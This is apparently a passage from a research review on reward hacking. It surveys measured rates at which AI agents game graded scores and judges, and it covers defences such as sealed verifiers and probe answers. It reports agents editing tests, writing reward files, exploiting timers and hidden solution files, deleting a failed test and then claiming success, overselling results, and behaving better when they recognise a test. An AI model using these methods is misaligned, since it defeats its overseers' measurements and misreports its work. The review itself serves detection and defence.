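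Wang and colleagues also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. A larger bonus led to earlier exploitation, but it didn't change the order in which the policy found the biases and made little difference to how fast exploitation spread afterwards. At every bonus size, the format feature took about 140 steps to go from 20 to 30 percent of responses. When asked directly for that format, the model produced it only 66 percent of the time, compared with at least 95 percent for the other features. Even 0.3 is a large bonus when a clean score above 0.5 counts as success, so these runs don't show how small a bias must be before a policy doesn't learn to exploit it.

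Exploitation also made the policy's answers worse. Training on the clean score raised the policy's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1.

The researchers then built an agent that uses training logs to find when exploitation began. It had access to the prompts, responses, rubrics and biased scores, but not the clean scores. The best version found the exploit in all six runs, and its estimates of the starting step fell outside the ranges in the table by a total of 11 steps. General coding agents also found all six exploits but estimated their starting steps less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step in isolation, missed three of the six. Every run contained an exploit, so this comparison does not measure false alarms.

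### Judges that approve empty answers and stock phrases

A judge's error can be as simple as approving an answer that contains no solution. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had learned to write only an opener, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", and the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, approved these answers. Gupta and Joshi report that "Thought Process:" came to make up 94 percent of the policy's outputs.

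Zhao and colleagues then gave ten such responses, including a blank space and a colon, to various judges on five sets of questions. Each judge had the correct answer and returned a pass or a fail.

| Judge | Average approval (%) | Highest approval for any response and question set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
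| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| GPT-o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained | 0.1 | 2.9 |

The larger Qwen judge was not reliably safer than the smaller one. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote of five verdicts lowered the 72-billion-parameter model's average approval rate to 50.9 percent but raised the 7-billion-parameter model's to 40.4 percent. Hiding the question, so that the judge only compared the response with the correct answer, cut the larger model's approvals from 87.6 percent to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62.3 to 50.1 percent on general reasoning questions.

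Zhao and colleagues produced the retrained judge in the last row by taking 20,000 model-written solutions, keeping only the first sentence of each, labelling them as wrong, and adding them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The judge's agreement with human graders stayed high. But the team tested it only on fixed responses, and a policy in training can search for new ones.

In *AdvJudge-Zero*, Li, Wu and Liu (2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on 500 mathematics problems, ten times with the original Qwen3-30B judge supplying the scores and ten times with a version retrained to reject strings that had fooled judges. They counted a run as collapsed if the judge approved at least 200 wrong answers among 8,000. Five runs collapsed with the original judge and none with the retrained one, and the average number of wrong approvals fell from 655 to 42. On easier problems, collapses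 fell from three to none. Across both sets of problems, 88 percent of the original judge's wrong approvals went to empty answers. The retrained judge rejected nearly all empty answers, although its training had concentrated on other strings.

Even with the retrained judge, answers shrank to an average of fewer than 30 words in two of the ten runs on the first set of problems. Gupta and Joshi note that newly discovered strings could still fool the retrained judges between 8.75 and 31 percent of the time. A judge that does well on fixed strings can also still fail in training. One called general-verifier accepted fewer than 4 percent of the strings that Li and colleagues tried, yet all five training runs with it collapsed. When a solution broke off before giving an answer, this judge made up an answer and approved it.

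Most of this evidence concerns pass-or-fail verdicts, but judges that give graded scores can have the same weakness. Li and colleagues took strings that had fooled a yes-or-no judge and gave them to a model that rates responses from 1 to 5. The model rated the strings 4 or 5 about 81 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for ordinary poor responses.

A designer can estimate before training which of these weaknesses a policy is likely to find. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) combines how often the policy already produces a kind of string with how often the judge accepts it. If 4 percent of responses contain the string and the judge accepts 10 percent of those, one response in 250 earns an undeserved reward. In that paper's set-up, this comes to about one undeserved reward per training step, or 300 over a full run. It took roughly that many for a policy to exploit a deliberately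 flawed judge. The estimate covers only the strings the designer thought to test.

### Scoring open-ended work in stages

A designer can reduce a judge's influence by counting its rubric score only after a response passes simpler checks. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* that scores for open-ended work should keep validity, completion and presentation distinct. They trained a model to write interactive web applications. An application scores 0 if its output format is wrong or its source code is invalid, and 0.1 if the code is valid but would fail when run. A working application scores between 0.2 and 1.0, losing points for each unmet rubric item according to the item's importance and the severity of the fault.

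Before this training, 26.85 percent of the model's applications passed on the MiniAppBench benchmark. An all-or-nothing reward for meeting the whole rubric raised the pass rate only to 27.00 percent, while the staged reward raised it to 33.00 percent. The researchers then used the judge's explanations to find the code responsible for each fault. The pass rate rose to 41.25 percent when they gave that code up to three times the normal weight in updates from responses with a negative advantage.

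The stages guarantee only that a working application outscores a broken one. Once an application works, deductions for missing functions and poor presentation go into the same total. The judge is a model that infers from the source code how an application would behave, so code that looks right but fails in a browser could earn undeserved credit. Jin and colleagues provide good evidence that staged feedback produces better applications, but the pass rates do not show whether the policy also learned to write code that the judge overrates.

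### Does ranking remove a judge's bias?

Another approach is to ask the judge which of two responses is better. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that individual scores become uninformative as a policy improves. The judge may score every response in a group between 0.8 and 0.9, with random variation about as large as the real differences. Group normalisation then magnifies the noise.

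ArenaRL replaces the scores with a knockout tournament:

1. The policy writes one response by always choosing the most probable next token, and samples the others at random.
2. The judge compares each of the others with the first response, which gives a provisional ranking.
3. The responses enter a knockout in which the highest-ranked initially meet the lowest-ranked. Responses that survive longer rank higher, and average scores from earlier comparisons break ties.
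4. The best of *N* responses receives a reward of 1, the worst receives 0, and the others are evenly spaced between them. GRPO's usual normalisation follows.

The judge compares each pair twice, once in each order, to cancel any bias toward the response shown first. A knockout among 16 responses takes 30 comparisons, while comparing every pair would take 120. In a test with groups of eight, the knockout did almost as well as comparing every pair, with an average win rate of 32.5 percent against 32.9 percent.

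The table shows the main results for a model with 8 billion parameters. Win rates are against answers from stronger models and exclude research tasks on which the model gave no valid answer.

| Training | Travel planning, wins (%) | Research, wins (%) | Research, valid answers (%) | Writing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 16.4 | 16.7 | 32 | 72.2 |
| GRPO with individual scores | 16.4 | 25.2 | 17 | 73.6 |
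| ArenaRL | 41.8 | 64.3 | 99 | 80.3 |

The gains are large, but ranking may not account for all of them. ArenaRL's judge read the model's reasoning and tool use as well as its answer, while GRPO's judge read only the answer. A judge can also notice a missing answer without comparing responses, so the rise in valid answers from 17 to 99 percent suggests that something besides ranking contributed. The judge used in training, Qwen3-Max, was also one of the two evaluators for travel and research. Zhang and colleagues report that the model evaluations agreed with human ones 73.9 percent of the time, so it is unlikely that the gains come only from learning what that judge scores highly.

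Ranking limits the size of a judge's errors. Suppose four responses have true qualities of 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, and the judge gives extra credit to the worst one for praising itself. The table shows the resulting GRPO advantages.

| Extra credit | Self-praising response, scores | Self-praising response, ranks | Best response, scores | Best response, ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.34 | +1.34 |
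| 0.10 | +1.52 | +1.34 | +0.17 | +0.45 |
| 1.00 | +1.73 | +1.34 | −0.53 | +0.45 |

When rewards are based on ranks, a huge scoring error does no more harm than one just large enough to put the self-praising response first, and training still reinforces the best honest response. But the self-praising response still gets the largest advantage, even though it is the worst. Ranking also spreads rewards over the full range, no matter how similar the responses are. In a group of 16, the top-ranked response always gets +1.63 and the bottom one −1.63, even if all 16 are equally good. As a policy improves and its responses become more alike, a smaller bias is enough to decide the order.

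Comparing each pair of responses in both orders cancels a judge's bias towards a position, but not a bias towards self-praise or length, because those features stay with the response when the order changes. Ranking therefore rescales this kind of bias without removing it. In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues described earlier, the judges also compared pairs, and one policy's quality still rose and then fell sharply.

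A policy can learn to exploit the comparison between responses. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), a policy trained with a pairwise judge learned to restate the user's request with extra requirements that its own response met. GPT-4.1, acting as a judge, tended to treat these requirements as the user's. This put the competing response at a disadvantage, because its writer had never seen them.

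## How often do AI agents game measured scores in practice?

Reported rates of gaming range from below 1 percent of runs to more than 60 percent, and much of that range comes from differences between the tests. Some tasks contain flaws that an agent can exploit and others don't, and studies differ in how they define and detect exploits. Some studies count every attempt, while others count only attempts that earned credit. Most of the agents described below had finished training before they were given the task, so the rates reflect behavior they already had.

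### Kernels and program search

The best-known early case involved GPU kernels. In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. The company reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over common PyTorch operations, but outside users soon found that some of the kernels did not do the required work. Sakana AI acknowledged that the system had found a fault in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and it revised its claims. Because an evolutionary search builds on its highest-scoring programs, one program with a false timing can influence many later programs even if nobody updates a model's weights.

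*CUDA-L1* (2025) describes training a model to write kernels by reinforcement learning, with measured speed-up as the reward. In an early version, 82 of 250 generated kernels (33 percent) exploited this continuous score by moving work to where the timer did not count it. These exploits were common enough to make the apparent average speed-up of 18 times meaningless.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search, on 67 mathematics problems. The search sometimes exploited the scorer instead of solving the problem, for example when a condition had to hold everywhere but the scorer checked it only at sample points. The researchers describe this as a recurring difficulty but do not give a rate.

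METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that agents working on software development and AI research tasks tried, often successfully, to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing solution. OpenAI's o3 did this in 39 of 128 runs (30 percent) on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks with graded scores. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent).

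METR thinks at least part of this gap arose because agents could usually read the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but not on HCAST. RE-Bench's graded scores may also have contributed. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to give the same agents the same tasks, with a graded score in one condition and a pass mark in the other.

### Automated research: Open-Endedness Bench

The most detailed counts for graded research tasks come from *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 119 existing agent runs. In 91 of these, from a benchmark called PostTrainBench, an agent had ten hours on one GPU to train a small language model to do well on a chosen test. The trained model receives a graded score, and an obvious way for the agent to cheat is to train it on the test.

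A judge model, GLM-5.3, read each run's record and decided whether an action broke a rule, such as the ban on training on test items or the ban on picking a random seed by its score. It voted three times on each question and had to quote the record, and a program checked that the quotes appeared there. PostTrainBench's auditors had separately ruled on 90 of the runs.

| Test the small model had to pass | Runs flagged by the judge | Instances per run | Runs ruled cheating by the auditors |
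|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL (calling software functions) | 10 of 14 | 2.29 | 8 of 14 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 3 of 12 | 0.25 | 0 of 11 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 5 of 20 | 0.25 | 1 of 20 |
| GPQA (advanced science questions) | 2 of 10 | 0.20 | 0 of 10 |
| Arena-Hard (writing) | 3 of 20 | 0.15 | 2 of 20 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0 of 15 | 0.00 | 0 of 15 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that whether agents game the score depends on the task, and how they game it depends on the model. The first claim fits the table well, since BFCL accounts for about 32 of the 45 instances and no run of any agent gamed AIME.

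The models favoured different methods. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 produced 24 of the 36 instances among the six main models, and in 22 of those the agent looked at which test items its model had failed, wrote training data to cover them, and tested again. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 produced four instances between them, and in three of those the agent reran one recipe with different random seeds and kept the highest-scoring result. Claude Fable 5 used the widest range of methods, including tuning its model to the test's answer format.

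The models differed greatly in how often they gamed the score. On tasks where at least one run gamed the score, GLM-5.2 averaged 1.6 instances per run and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.1. These averages are rough because each model had only about two runs per task, and most of the instances came from a single task.

Agents also reported many false gains without breaking any rule. In a contest to train a small language model quickly, only 16 percent of the experiments that agents called improvements beat the run's best result so far. On a set of chip-design tasks, the figure was 29 percent. In the speed contest, rerunning the same configuration changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did, and 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on a false gain. Agents' own reports of noisy scores will therefore overstate progress even when the agents follow the rules.

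### OWE-Bench and its audit

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) reports a much lower rate on its 26 engineering tasks, which have continuous scores and no pass mark. The tasks include writing GPU kernels, designing an aircraft and speeding up a database. Fourteen models each attempted every task eight times, and the researchers audited all 2,912 trials. They gave a trial zero if the model had intentionally cheated and the exploit reached the submitted work.

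This rule changed the scores of eight trials, or 0.3 percent. These were the successful exploits; the other cheating trials had already scored zero. Restoring the original scores would not have changed any model's rank.

The low figure reflects the tasks at least as much as the models. The verifier runs separately from the agent's workspace and uses hidden cases. Before accepting a task, the developers also told agents to maximise the score without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the verifier's source code. Only 26 of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automated checks reached the final benchmark. CUDA-L1's early timer had no comparable protection.

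The audit also leaves out the milder problem of agents fitting their solutions to the test cases they are given. On the 21 tasks where the comparison was possible, submissions scored on average 18 points out of 100 higher on the cases that agents could test against than on the hidden ones. For Gemini 4 Argon, the gap was 35 points. Some of the gap arises because a few tasks have hidden cases that differ from the provided ones by design. But Cole and colleagues found that Argon had fitted its solutions to the provided cases on the computer-aided design tasks and three software tasks.

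This behavior raises the visible score by more than it improves the work, though nobody would call it tampering. If a designer trained a policy only on the provided cases, the reward would include all of that excess. Cole and colleagues suggest that models may have learned this habit from training on visible tests, but they have not tested the idea.

### Pass-or-fail tasks and everyday use

For comparison, the *K2-Horizon* report audits runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks that an agent either passes or fails. The K2 Team flagged 24 of 500 passes for cheating, which lowered the pass rate from 70.2 to 66.9 percent. The flagged runs were about 5 percent of passes, or 3 percent of all attempts. The count excludes any runs in which the agent tried to cheat and still failed.

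*Reward Hacking Benchmark* tests 13 models on tasks that require long chains of tool use and offer natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or working out the answer from nearby metadata. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for a version of DeepSeek-R1. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five cheated at least some of the time and that most would not admit it when asked.

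Evidence from ordinary work is scarcer. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study for the research group Transluce, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that the agent seriously oversold its success in about 2 percent of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. These sessions had no numerical reward, so the person reading the agent's report was in effect the verifier.

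Cheating rates can change sharply when agents see each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when the shared record was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent cheated.

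Marking a cheat as rejected did little to stop agents from copying it. When Vaid changed only the label, most agents still copied the rejected cheat. The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record, where 70 percent of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat again, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Evolutionary program search usually shows a model the best earlier programs, so an exploit might spread the same way there. But Vaid's tests were pass-or-fail, and nobody has run the equivalent experiment with a graded score.

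### Planting exploits to measure them

Most of these studies depend on someone recognising a hack after it happens. Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, avoid this by planting the exploits themselves. They wrap an existing environment, in this case a collection of text games, in software that gives the agent a small simulated file system. Some files are harmless, while others contain an opportunity to cheat. Every action passes through the wrapper, so a program can record exactly when the agent uses one of these opportunities.

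They planted four kinds of opportunity:

- a hidden file with the solution to a puzzle
- a bug in the game's source code
- a file containing the opponent's instructions
- a file whose contents the opponent will read on its next turn

The study tested 12 models on 21 games. Each model played each game three times in a row and repeated this sequence five times. A sequence counts as a hack if the agent used a planted opportunity at least once. The table shows the share of sequences that count as hacks for a selection of the models. The games end in a win or a loss, so these results are mostly for pass-or-fail tasks.

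| Model | Hidden solution (%) | Bug (%) | Reading opponent's instructions (%) | Altering opponent's input (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 28 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 8.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8 | 36 | 0 | 0 | 9.5 |
| o3 | 29.1 | 35 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2 | 8 | 34.3 | 31.4 | 20.2 |
| GLM-5.1 | 10 | 28 | 60.0 | 5.7 | 25.9 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3 | 32 | 25.7 | 0 | 28.5 |
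| All 12 models | 12.7 | 34.8 | 17.5 | 3.8 | 17.2 |

A model's rate for one kind of exploit hardly predicts its rate for another. Gemini 3.1 Pro exploited the bug less often than any other model in the table but altered its opponent's input far more often. A test that allows only one kind of exploit could therefore rank the models in almost any order. The bug rates come from only five games per model, so small differences between models mean little.

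Roth and colleagues also varied the difficulty of three puzzles, and most models hacked more often as the puzzles got harder. This matters for training on graded scores because designers who want room for improvement will choose hard tasks, where legitimate progress is slow.

When three models played ten games of Wordle in a row and remembered the earlier ones, they often did not hack until several games in. Once a model had hacked, it almost always hacked again. Short tests may therefore miss exploits that an agent would find in a longer session.

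The method counts any reading of the hidden solution file as a hack, even if the agent was only looking around and did not use what it read. It also misses every exploit that the designers did not plant. But because the detector is fixed, a change in the rate reflects a change in behaviour rather than in a judge's opinion. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) extends the method to realistic command-line tasks.

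### Do instructions help?

Telling agents not to cheat reduces gaming in most tests, but the size of the reduction varies widely. In the puzzle experiments, all five models hacked less when the prompt required them to follow the rules, and even less when it explicitly forbade hacking, but none stopped completely. Telling the agent that it would be replaced if it lost had little effect, though Claude and Gemini hacked slightly less.

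METR had less success using prompts to discourage gaming. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a report from MIRI, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, gives METR's results for one task. The agent gamed the task in 80 percent of runs with the original prompt, 80 percent when asked not to cheat and 70 percent when asked not to reward hack. When the prompt asked it to use methods the designer had probably intended, the rate rose to 95 percent.

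A later comparison uses tasks with no honest solution, so every pass is a hack. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of Anthropic's published evaluations, an instruction not to hack lowered Claude Opus 4.6's hacking rate on impossible coding problems from 45.0 to 37.5 percent, and Claude Mythos Preview's from 37.5 to 20.0 percent. On impossible tasks in a computer's graphical interface, the same kind of instruction lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 percent, but Opus 4.6's rose from 24.0 to 31.6 percent. Mythos Preview, the newer model, seems to respond better to such instructions, and a designer can't assume that an older model will respond at all.

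### Why one model can have several rates

Two tests from late 2026 found different rates of gaming for the same two models, though both results could be correct. The security company Gray Swan measured a rate of 4.1 percent for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports about 10 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 30 percent for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark still in development.

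Part of the difference may come from how many opportunities to cheat each environment offers. Peralice's benchmark consists largely of honeypots, which are environments built to offer an obvious way to cheat, while natural tasks vary widely in how many flaws they contain. In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted past incidents into eight recurring kinds of flaw and built a system in which coding agents search benchmarks for them. The same model will game a benchmark with several of these flaws more often than one with none.

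The measured rate depends just as much on how gaming is defined. On the PostTrainBench runs, Shi and colleagues' judge flagged 23 of 91 (25 percent), while the benchmark's auditors found cheating in 11 of 90 (12 percent). The judge flagged 10 of those 11, so it largely agreed with the auditors on what they counted as cheating. The auditors counted only training on test items and using a forbidden model, while the judge also counted choosing a lucky seed and reporting a score on part of the test as if it covered the whole test. Some of the judge's extra flags may be mistakes, but the wider definition would have raised the rate even if the judge had made none.

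Gray Swan's definition is wider still. It covers tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one of its cases, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software builds and deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent did free up the space, so the fault was in deleting that file, not in the measurement.

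The choice of detector has a smaller effect when the cheating is blatant. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three detectors on programming problems: held-out tests, judge models and a check for edits to the test files. They found that the judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases and that held-out tests added little. A check for edited files would miss an agent that wrote the expected outputs into its program, but a judge reading the code could detect this.

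Subtler cases are harder to detect, even for people. When peralice's graders marked some of Fable 5.2's runs as cheating, peralice at first took these for false alarms because the model's explanations sounded honest. A closer look showed that the code used materially different numbers from the ones the model had described. An auditor who read only the model's account would have found no cheating in those runs.

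### Are newer models gaming less?

The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, as covered in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 6 December 2026). The tracker's reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.1 percent for GPT-6.2 Sol and 8.0 percent for Gemini 4 Neon.

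*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these two companies had the seven lowest cheating rates. The rates were between 16.6 and 44.1 percent for four open-weight models, 50.9 percent for Grok 4.7, and 62.8 percent for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The difference between 0.8 percent and the 30 percent that METR measured for o3 in 2025 is weak evidence of improvement, because the tasks, definitions and detectors all differ. METR's agents could often read the scoring code, and METR measured only 0.7 percent for o3 on HCAST. Comparing older and newer models on the same test is more informative.

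| Test | Older model (%) | Newer model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues, planted exploits | o3, 16.0 | GPT-5.4, 8.5 |
| Anthropic, impossible coding problems | Claude Opus 4.6, 45.0 | Claude Mythos Preview, 37.5 |
| Gray Swan, ordinary tasks | Claude Opus 5, 14.1 | Claude Opus 5.5, 4.1 |
| peralice, one honeypot | Claude Fable 5.1, 57 | Claude Fable 5.2, 34 |

All four rates fell, though not always steadily. GPT-5-Codex, which came between o3 and GPT-5.4, had a rate of 23.3 percent on the planted exploits. The Gray Swan result is fairly solid, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent and excludes the older model's rate. Together these comparisons support a real decline in how often the two companies' newest models game tests, but not a general decline across AI models, given the results for Grok 4.7 and the cheating that the UK institute found in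 all five models it tested as late as July 2026.

The rate may also fall more on tests than in ordinary use. In the honeypot from the table, peralice added one line to the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57 to 53 percent. If Fable 5.2 can sometimes recognise a test without being told, its measured rate will be lower than its rate on real work. Peralice did the work in a couple of days, tested only one environment for this comparison, and calls the work tentative.

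The evidence of a decline is weakest for graded scores, because most of these tests measure only whether an agent completed a task. Peralice also gave Fable 5.2 a task scored on how fast a program runs, with known flaws in the grader and a target that was hard to reach. The model moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program the grader measured, and tailored its optimisations to the test data. Peralice's overall impression is that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does, and that it improved greatly only on the more recognisable kinds of cheating.

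## How can a score be made harder to exploit?

A designer can close many loopholes before training starts by changing the task or its verifier. These defences block most known exploits but sometimes reject honest work. Most of the evidence comes from pass-or-fail tasks, and it usually measures how often agents can cheat, not what a policy learns from the improved verifier.

### Giving invalid solutions no credit

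In the earlier timing example, the program with the faulty 0.001-second timing got the largest advantage, +1.34, even with a clipped score. If a validity check catches this program and sets its score to zero, its advantage falls to −1.52, and the legitimate 60-second program's advantage rises from +0.45 to +1.18.

The tasks in RSI-Forge, which have graded scores, use two layers of such checks. A program first checks each submission's files, interfaces, correctness conditions and use of resources. A judge model then reads the code and looks for violations of the task's own rules. Wang and colleagues give zero reward to any submission that breaks a rule, however well it performs. The judge model can catch violations that a program would miss, but it has the weaknesses described earlier.

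A rule has little effect if nothing enforces it. *K2-Horizon* reports that agents bypassed instructions such as "do not use tool X" when the verifier did not check them. One agent evaded a list of banned words by wrapping the forbidden tool in a small C program.

A softer approach is to subtract a penalty from the score for each violation. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a page of advice for AlphaEvolve users, warns that the search may still favor solutions that break the rule if the violation adds more to the score than the penalty subtracts. If a violation raises the score by 10 points and the penalty term is 4, the penalty's weight must exceed 2.5 for obeying the rule to score higher, and the designer rarely knows the gain in advance. The page recommends using a much larger weight and, if that fails, stating in the problem description that solutions that break the rule are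 invalid regardless of their score.

Giving every invalid response a score of zero avoids having to choose a penalty weight, but it discards information. A packing with one overlapping block then scores the same as an empty file, and a group in which every response is slightly invalid gives the policy no training signal.

Weighted sums have a similar weakness, because a search can raise one part of the score and neglect the rest. Google Cloud suggests lowering that part's weight, and finding the right weight may take two or three trial runs. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter rule for long tasks with several stages. Each stage gets a partial score between 0 and 1, but its credit cannot exceed the lowest score among the stages it depends on. Suppose three consecutive stages have weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and an agent half-finishes the first but produces perfect-looking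 results for the other two. A plain weighted sum would give 0.85, while this rule gives 0.5.

### Grading on new cases

Fixed test cases encourage overfitting. The K2 Team found that a lookup table with 25 entries could pass some of its tasks. On others, a program could recognise the output of a random generator with a fixed seed. The team added a probe that replays memorised outputs and adopted the rule that a verifier must grade the requirement stated in the instructions, not a sample of cases.

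*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on models from Xiaomi, gives an example of grading the requirement. In its cybersecurity tasks, an agent must write an input that triggers a particular bug. Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so a verifier that accepted any crash would be easy to satisfy. One existing method accepts an input if it crashes the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. This can give the wrong result if the repair was incomplete or the two versions also differ in other ways. *MiMo-V2.6* instead compares the type and location of the crash with those in the original bug report, a check that gives the same result every time.

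Open-ended tasks rarely allow such an exact check, so their designers rely on held-out cases. In RSI-Forge's weather task, agents can test their methods on 160 development cases, but the final score comes from 324 cases generated under different simulation conditions. Agents don't see their held-out scores while they work. The different conditions matter because a method tuned to the development cases might also do well on a random selection of similar ones. A model that coded the transcripts found score-chasing without good evidence of real improvement in 46 percent of Claude Opus 5's sessions and 82 percent of Claude Haiku 4.5's. This often meant fitting constants to the development cases.

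Held-out cases give less protection if their scores become the training reward. The cases are never in the policy's input, but each update favours responses that scored well on them, so the policy can still adapt to a fixed set over many steps. Generating new cases for each step prevents this but adds noise. Suppose scores on single cases vary with a standard deviation of 0.2 because some cases are harder than others. If every response gets its own 25 cases, the choice of cases alone gives its score a standard deviation of 0.04, which group normalisation can magnify. Using the same 25 new cases for the whole group removes most of this noise, because every response is then tested at the same difficulty.

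Google Cloud recommends fixing random seeds to make the evaluation repeatable and testing the winning programs on held-out data after the search. Testing at the end suits a search that produces a few programs to check. In reinforcement learning, it would reveal overfitting only after training had reinforced it.

### Separating the agent from the grader

The largest class of exploits that the K2 Team found arose because the agent had full administrator rights in the same container that later ran the verifier. The agent could therefore replace the Python interpreter, write the reward file in advance, or leave a program running that changed the reward after grading.

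The team now gives the agent an ordinary user account. Before grading, the verifier clears and seals the reward directory and stops any programs the agent left behind. If one of these steps fails, the verifier gives no reward. After these changes, this class of exploits disappeared from audits. The tasks were pass-or-fail, but the same tricks would work on a graded score, since an agent that can write the reward file can write any number in it.

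An agent can still find the answer elsewhere when the grader is isolated. In the K2 Team's audit of Terminal-Bench, only 2 of the 24 flagged passes involved manipulating the tests. In the other 22, the agent used answers left in the task's files, copied a published fix, or downloaded the benchmark's solution.

Xiaomi's developers found similar leaks in coding tasks where the agent must fix a known bug in public software. Agents copied the fix after installing a newer version of the program or looking up the original discussion of the bug. The developers removed build logs, leftover patches and later versions from each task's files, and blocked network access.

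RSI-Forge's evaluator loads the test data into memory and deletes the copy on disk before it runs the submitted code. Agents still gained access to held-out material or another run's graded record in 22 of 480 sequences of sessions. Excluding these sequences changed no model's median score by more than 0.006, which is reassuring for a comparison of models. However, such leaks could become common if models were trained on the score.

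### Probes that try to earn reward without working

A verifier that gives the reference solution full marks may still accept nonsense. The K2 Team therefore submits empty, wrong, malformed, truncated and partly correct answers to each of its pass-or-fail science tasks, and all of them must score 0. In a separate audit, the team checks whether an agent could reach the answer or edit the tests. For problem sets drawn from mathematical proofs, it also checks whether an answer can pass by guessing or by repeating a quantity given in the question.

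An agent can score points in the K2 Team's simulator tasks without any skill, so these tasks require a different kind of probe. A strategy that uses only the information available to the agent must beat both doing nothing and acting randomly by a set margin, averaged over the same random seeds. A comparison with doing nothing would have exposed the weakness in the simulated hopper task described earlier.

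Hu and colleagues apply 14 probes to tasks that have both a pass-or-fail verifier and a graded progress score. The probes include copying the input, writing an empty file in the right format, and hard-coding the answer for one random seed. Each probe must score exactly 0 on both.

Many graded tasks cannot meet that standard. If a constant answer scores 0.3, the designer might subtract 0.3 from every score, but group normalisation would cancel the change. The designer also has to set negative results to zero, so that an attempt scores above zero only if it beats the constant answer. Attempts below that level then all score zero, so training can no longer favour the better ones among them.

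Google Cloud's advice includes several probes for evolved programs. The evaluator should:

- reject code that contains forbidden commands, such as those that inspect the system or run arbitrary text as code;
- confirm that the program has changed only where the task allows changes;
- run the program twice on the same input and compare the outputs;
- treat a run that finishes within microseconds as probably hard-coded.

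The page also recommends keeping the scoring code in a file that the model cannot see. It gives no data on how well its recommendations work.

### Testing whether a score responds to its cause

A probe checks that bad work scores badly. Hu and colleagues also check that each part of the reward depends on the right thing. If *c* is one component of the reward, *s*\* is a finished piece of work that passes, and *μ*(*s*\*) is the same work after someone has damaged whatever *c* should measure, the test requires

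$$c(\mu(s^*)) < c(s^*)$$

For example, one component of the score might reward correct sales totals in a database. The designer takes a correct database, changes some of the totals and scores it again. If the component's score doesn't fall, it may be checking only that the table exists.

The same test could be useful for measured scores. A designer could insert a delay into a GPU kernel and check that its measured speed drops. If the speed stays the same, the timer doesn't cover the part of the program that contains the delay, so an agent could move work there without lowering its measured speed.

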